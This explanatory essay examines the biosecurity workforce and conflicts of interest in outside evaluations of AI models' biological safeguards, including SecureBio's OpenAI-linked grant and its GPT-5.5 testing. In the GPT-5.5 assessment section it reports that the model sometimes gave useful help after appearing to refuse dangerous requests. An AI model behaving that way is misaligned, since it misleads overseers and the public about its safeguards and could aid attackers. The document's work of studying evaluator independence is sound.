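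The equation also shows no loss when a specialist moves from physical defences to AI work at a nonprofit in the field. Gopal and Jasper Götting both worked on physical defences before moving to AI at SecureBio, so neither would have counted as a departure at that point. Organisations working on physical defences were still looking for staff in July 2026, when Blueprint Biosecurity advertised for people to work on respirators and on making buildings safer.

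### Replacing senior people

Two organisations in the field have recently lost the leaders of their biology or AI work, and both have filled the posts. Jaime Yassif stepped down as head of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biology programme at the end of 2025. In March 2026 NTI announced that Jake Jordan would succeed her, so the gap was at most about three months.

Jordan had worked at NTI from 2018 to 2020, when he set up and led its biosecurity innovation programme. He had since advised senior officials at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, and managed $400 million of scientific and consulting contracts. As in his case, people who leave the field's small nonprofits sometimes come back with more experience. NTI also seems to have filled the post from government biodefence, so no other health-security centre lost its director.

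When Donoughe left SecureBio for RAND in 2026, Götting succeeded him as director of its AI group, having led the group's research since 2024. Three other senior staff now lead applied research, foundational research and engineering. In the post announcing the departure, Ben Mueller said that SecureBio had not needed to hire from outside, and he credited Donoughe for this. An internal promotion leaves a vacancy lower down, but SecureBio's team had just tripled and had people to move up.

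Neither Yassif, whom NTI lists with another firm, nor Donoughe is known to have joined an AI company. Their cases show that well-known organisations could replace their leaders, but not how the field copes when an AI company hires one. Organisations also usually announce successions like these, while a small nonprofit that couldn't replace its only respirator specialist would have little reason to say so publicly.

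AI companies compete with biosecurity nonprofits for the same experienced people. The July newsletter listed a Google DeepMind post leading its work on threat models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks alongside openings at Sentinel Bio, Blueprint Biosecurity and other nonprofits. Sentinel Bio was looking for a chief operating officer and a senior grantmaker.

The equation treats every person as equal, but a new fellow cannot do what someone with 15 years in the field can. Suppose one leaver did as much work as three newcomers. The 7.5 people's work lost in the middle column would then equal the work of 22.5 newcomers, against 20 newcomers gained, and the gain would become a small loss. Any ratio above about 2.7 also produces a loss. The high salaries that AI companies offer experienced people suggest that a ratio of three isn't far-fetched, at least for the most senior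 specialists.

The field has no shortage of juniors. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security turned away more than 240 applicants for its 2026 fellowship. But fellowships need mentors, and the mentors are the senior people AI companies want to hire. If one of them leaves, several juniors may lose a supervisor. The field could therefore grow every year and still become less able to run its most difficult projects.

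### Separating AI from the federal cuts

American government bodies have lost biosecurity staff for reasons unrelated to AI. The White House team shrank from as many as 30 people to almost none. The worked example's high-loss column assumes a loss of the same size to AI work. Carmen Shaw, in the Pandora Report (2025), blamed political interference and shrinking institutions for gaps in the country's readiness for a biological emergency. Most of the staff these bodies lost worked on outbreaks and biodefence in general, outside Bakerlee's narrow field.

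A list of former officials now at AI companies does not show whether the companies caused them to leave government unless it includes when and why each one left. Suppose an official lost her White House post in 2025 and joined an AI company in 2026. Her government work had already stopped, so hiring her did not shrink the biosecurity workforce. If she had resigned from a secure post to take the same job, the hire would have caused the loss of all that work.

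The cuts could also affect the supply of senior staff. Former officials are among the few people with enough experience to fill a senior post at a nonprofit, and some may take one, as Jordan did after years of work with federal agencies. Over a longer period, though, fewer government posts would give newcomers fewer places to gain that experience, leaving both AI companies and nonprofits with fewer senior people to hire.

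## Can specialists who depend on AI companies still judge them independently?

With about 160 people, the field struggles both to staff its own projects and to check AI companies' work. When Anthropic announces that a model falls short of its threshold for new biological weapons, a useful critic has to understand laboratory biology and model testing, and should ideally have used that model with its filters off. Few people qualify, and those who do may already work for the company, do paid work for it as outsiders, receive its grants or have former colleagues on its staff. Anjali Gopal, for example, signed SecureBio's advice to the American government in 2024 and was working with Anthropic by August 2025, and SecureBio tests Anthropic's models.

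Ties to AI companies do the most damage where a finding rests on opinion. A computer marks a multiple-choice exam the same way whoever pays for it, but a person has to judge whether a flawed plan would still have helped an attacker. Companies have relied more on such judgments since their models began to outscore experts on the exams. Reviewers have even more room for leniency when they assess safeguards. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research institute GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether a company's safeguards work or how they compare with another's. A reviewer who liked the company could call its filter adequate without breaking any rule.

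### Money, secrecy and the next job

Salary and equity are the most obvious tie. OpenAI offers equity to the biologists it hires, so a biologist whose findings delay a release may lose money. Giving the money away doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest. One Anthropic employee, who had pledged half of their equity to charity, argued online that their own shares hardly affected their bias, because the causes they cared about stood to receive far more from colleagues' shares. Biosecurity is one of the causes that Anthropic employees fund, so a biologist there could want the company to prosper even if she wanted no money for herself.

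Employment can also affect what people write. Joe Carlsmith, who studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy, explained his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He stressed that he spoke only for himself, but he showed the essay to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it. Even if they asked for no changes, a writer who expects such readers may leave out awkward points.

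Fees create a similar problem for whole organisations. An evaluator that wants repeat business has a reason not to upset its customer, as do accountants who audit the companies that pay them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes its precautions in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It generally charges the market rate, refuses any payment that depends on the result, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluations.

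A philanthropic funder isn't buying a verdict, but a grant recipient usually hopes for another grant and may avoid projects that would embarrass the funder, even if nobody asks them to. OpenAI said it had committed a total of $1 million to a set of grants that included one to NTI, but Scientific American reported that NTI's share was unclear. NTI also has a working group on how to compare the results of different biology evaluations. The group's project overview links to SecureBio and to Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

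Confidentiality terms are harder to assess in biology than in other fields because some secrecy protects the public. If an evaluator withholds a result, outsiders can't easily tell whether publishing it would have helped an attacker or embarrassed a company. According to NTI (2026), the NTI group uses only public information and general discussion, which avoids part of this problem. Its members therefore don't need a company's permission to publish, but they can't use what some of them may have learned under contract.

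The hope of a later job is probably the hardest tie to detect, since it needs no contract, leaves no record and can influence people the companies have never paid. In July 2026 Anthropic's job advertisement *National Security Policy Lead, Biotech* (2026) offered $295,000 to $345,000 for someone who held a top-secret clearance or had held one in the past two years. Anthropic preferred candidates with experience at the Commerce Department (which houses the American AI centre), the health department, the Pentagon or the National Security Council. An official who might want such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies long before applying. There is no public evidence that any official has softened a judgement for this reason, but such evidence would be very hard to find.

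### SecureBio and the OpenAI Foundation

SecureBio has several of these ties. Its AI group tests models from several companies, including OpenAI, while a separate group works on detecting new pathogens. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, gave the detection group $17.2 million. SecureBio plans to use the money over the next year to cut the time between taking a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three. It will also take nasal swabs in three more cities and pay consultants to look for ways an attacker could evade the system.

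The foundation's grant is very large by the field's standards. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records $4 million over three years from November 2024, or about $1.3 million a year. The foundation is giving about thirteen times as much per year. Open Philanthropy's separate $3.43 million grant to the detection programme is a fifth of the new sum.

The grant began with a conversation in May 2025 between the head of SecureBio's detection group and someone who worked on national security policy at OpenAI. When the SecureBio head told his team, they mainly replied that OpenAI could start by not making models that help attackers. The OpenAI employee later moved to the foundation, as did one of the company's co-founders, and the talks continued there. The foundation and the company have almost identical boards, and the foundation's endowment consists of its stake in the company.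 A report that hurt OpenAI's business could therefore, in principle, shrink the endowment that pays for SecureBio's detection work.

OpenAI also paid SecureBio's costs for testing GPT-5.5. The head of detection considered this a closer tie than the grant, because the money went to the people doing the judging.

SecureBio says the grant can pay only for detection and doesn't limit what anyone at SecureBio may study, publish or say. It also says its detection and AI groups have separate leaders, budgets and goals. The head of detection said he keeps the grant money in its own account and does not review the AI group's evaluations before publication. He said the foundation had insisted that it did not want to influence the AI group, and had checked that SecureBio's policies were strong enough.

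The second set covers evaluations generally. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others, and its public reports disclose which arrangement applied. Payment never depends on the result. Companies see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they cannot have findings removed for being unfavourable. If SecureBio withholds something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. This helps with the secrecy problem, although readers still have to trust SecureBio's word.

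These arrangements guard well against direct pressure, such as a funder asking for a kinder report. They do less to prevent indirect influence, because both groups belong to one organisation whose staff know who its big donors are. Apollo Research is stricter, since it accepts no grants or investments, beyond its evaluation contracts, from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI have nearly the same board, so calling them different organisations would be a weak defence. Apollo can follow its rule more easily because it has no pathogen-detection system to fund.

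### The GPT-5.5 assessment

The best test of SecureBio's independence came from 2 to 9 April 2026, when its AI group evaluated two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filter switched off. The group's leaders knew that SecureBio and the foundation had been discussing the grant for months, and that the talks looked promising but the foundation had not decided.

SecureBio published a critical assessment while the grant was still pending. It found that the model sometimes gave useful help after appearing to decline a dangerous request. It also concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern.

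This is good evidence that the grant did not stop SecureBio from publishing bad news, but it can't show whether the wording would have been harsher without the grant. The summary at the top of the assessment called the model's refusals relatively robust, with some reservations. The weakness that matters most here appears further down, and the head of detection later described it more bluntly than the summary had. The summary's milder wording could be an early sign of leniency. It may also have been accurate, because the summary had to cover long conversations in which the model mostly withheld practical detail, and ordinary users would have faced the filter that SecureBio's testers did not.

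SecureBio's later report on another OpenAI model, *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, again described gaps in the safeguards and put the model well behind the best performers at refusing high-risk requests. SecureBio also thanked OpenAI's preparedness team for the opportunity to run the tests and said it looked forward to more such work. The thanks are ordinary politeness, but OpenAI decides whether SecureBio gets to run more tests.

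### Two worries from inside SecureBio

When SecureBio announced the grant, its head of detection described his doubts. He worried less about explicit demands than about SecureBio slowly becoming more generous without being asked. He answered these doubts by pointing to the separation between the groups and to the April assessment. He promised that if anyone used the detection money to pressure the AI group, he would object publicly and resign if necessary. He also asked readers to point out anything unfairly positive or negative about OpenAI or Anthropic, since evaluators can overcorrect.

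A critic replied online that someone less scrupulous would replace him if he resigned, and that disclosing a payment does not make it harmless. The promise to resign is weak protection against drift, because drift is gradual and there is no obvious moment to resign over. Outside readers are better placed to notice it, but only if they can compare SecureBio's findings with someone else's.

His other worry, which he called his largest about this grant, was that it would give OpenAI political cover. The company could cite the foundation's money as proof that it was dealing with biological risk, and so escape pressure to do something more demanding. He replied that philanthropy should not excuse recklessness and that the public should reject the excuse if OpenAI offers it. He also doubted that the grant was good publicity, since many people regard engineered pandemics as science fiction and the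 foundation could have bought more goodwill by paying for museum visits. These replies are less reassuring than the ones about independence, because SecureBio can control what its evaluators publish but not how OpenAI uses SecureBio's name.

A related fear was that OpenAI would relax its own safeguards if it thought the world had better defences. The head of detection thought this effect would be small, because the system would give earlier warning of only some kinds of attack and could not prevent the harm. When the critic pressed him, he agreed that OpenAI had been reckless and that its reputation and legal exposure would not be enough to restrain it. But he thought commercial competition was driving this behaviour and the grant had almost no effect on it.

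He also said that refusing only money connected to OpenAI would have delayed the work by about six months. Refusing all money connected to AI companies, including donations from Anthropic employees and perhaps grants from Coefficient Giving, would probably have forced the group to shrink drastically or do work it thought less valuable. Coefficient Giving, the field's main funder, may count as connected partly because one of its co-founders is married to the president of Anthropic, a company that its grantees evaluate. The co-founder has disclosed the marriage publicly. A biosecurity nonprofit can turn down a particular donation, but it would struggle to find many large ones with no connection to AI.

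### Government testers and consultancies

Government institutes avoid the problem of company pay because taxpayers fund their testers' salaries, but they still need the companies' cooperation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists two outside biological evaluations, one from SecureBio and one from the American centre, then called CAISI. Companies take part in the centre's tests voluntarily, and NIST wrote in February 2026 that the centre worked "in close concert with industry" on measuring AI. Officials learn what the models can do through this close contact, but it also gives them a reason to avoid disputes with the companies.

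The head of detection at SecureBio thought access was by far the most worrying incentive for evaluators, ahead of fees and grants. Evaluators who are too negative may get less access next time. He had the impression that companies commonly allow only a short testing period because they want to release quickly, or provide a model only with its safeguards on, which hides what it could do without them. His preferred solution was a law requiring companies to give evaluators access, which would help both government and private testers.

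Officials also answer to ministers, who may have their own reasons to praise or attack a company. The American centre had stopped publishing its reports by August 2026, so a tester there could take no company money and still be unable to tell the public what she found. The British team publishes more, but Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab could receive twice as much support from OpenAI and Anthropic as from the government. This matters less than it would for a body that judges models, because the lab will work on defences.

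Consultancies have a narrower role. Deloitte scored the plans in Anthropic's weapons-planning trial of Claude Opus 4. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, Anthropic found the participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and put them in groups of eight to ten. None of the six other companies the institute compared had reported a trial of this kind, so Anthropic accepted a check that its competitors apparently had not. But Anthropic also commissioned the trial and published the result in its own system card, so Deloitte was independent only in scoring the plans.

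Deloitte is less likely than a small nonprofit to need any one AI company's fees, but its biology panel is anonymous, so outsiders cannot check whether the members have worked for Anthropic before. SecureBio depends more on money from AI companies, but it publishes its reports under its own name. For a reader deciding whom to believe, that openness is probably worth more than Deloitte's size.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the AI companies' industry body, wrote that third-party assessments can help confirm safety claims, add independence of method and supplement a company's expertise, "where appropriate". Supplementing a company's expertise is useful, but it is a different job from judging the company, and the same few specialists do both.

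Better reporting would let people with no ties to AI companies help judge them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed STREAM, a standard for what companies should disclose about their chemical and biological tests, so that readers can see what a company tested, how, and how the result affected its decision. Even this work drew on a small pool of specialists. Seth Donoughe and another author were at SecureBio, Luca Righetti was at GovAI, and the 23 experts they consulted included company staff. But a standard is easier to check than an opinion, because anyone can read it and see whether it is too lenient on the companies.

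*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that organisations such as Apollo Research, the evaluator METR and the British institute consistently avoid mentioning extinction, and that this silence is a symptom of dependence. Evaluators may also have a more innocent reason. SecureBio's head of detection personally wants AI development to slow down, but would keep that out of his group's reports because readers who disagreed would then dismiss the technical findings. Both motives would produce much the same report, so it is hard to tell from the reports whether evaluators are afraid to speak out or are protecting the credibility of their findings.

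### Staying inside or leaving

Some people think that safety-minded staff should leave the companies. On 8 October 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2026) addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He argued that safety teams were not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, and that their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to release. He did not condemn those who stayed, and acknowledged that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he runs that is trying to build safer AI.

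The case for staying depends partly on whether insiders can speak out. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, key colleagues who still worked there publicly endorsed his warning about AI companies, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Earlier resignations had not drawn such support. Anthropic's staff could evidently criticise the whole industry, including their employer, and keep their jobs.

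OpenAI provided a counterexample a month later when it fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They protested in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denying that they had leaked to the press and saying their contacts with outside groups had been part of their jobs. They said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with independent safety organisations. The letter gives only their side. They urged their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission and did not tell anyone to leave. They also asked the company to honour its promise to give outside auditors lasting access.

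The three also show how easily people move between judging companies and working for them. Jasmine Wang had led a team at the British institute before joining OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni had helped found Apollo Research. Benton (2026) went the other way, explaining in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he was joining METR because the public cannot see what happens inside the companies. He wrote about extinction while moving to an evaluator, which is slight evidence against the charge that evaluators dare not mention it. None of these people is a biologist, and company biologists do not seem to have been tested in public in the same way.

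Part of Bengio's argument applies very well to biologists. Anthropic could release Claude Fable 5 to the public because it had filters for biology, so the people who build those filters make models easier to release. If they all resigned, the company might delay its models, as Bengio would presumably like, or it might release them with worse filters. Which it did would depend on how firmly it kept to its own rules when it could no longer meet them, and nobody outside the company can be sure of that.

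Other parts fit less well. Bengio is mainly concerned with AI systems that escape human control, and a virologist has little to contribute to LawZero's work on that. She could instead work on outside evaluation, government testing or physical defences. Physical defences work whichever company builds the most dangerous model, and they do not require her to judge a former employer.

The value of staying also varies from job to job. Only company staff can read the messages of a customer who may be working on a weapon, as Anthropic's investigators did in the chikungunya case. A biologist who writes tests for models could do nearly the same work at SecureBio and publish more of it, if the companies kept giving SecureBio access. She therefore has a stronger case for leaving, though her old employer might replace her with a molecular biologist who had never thought about biological weapons.
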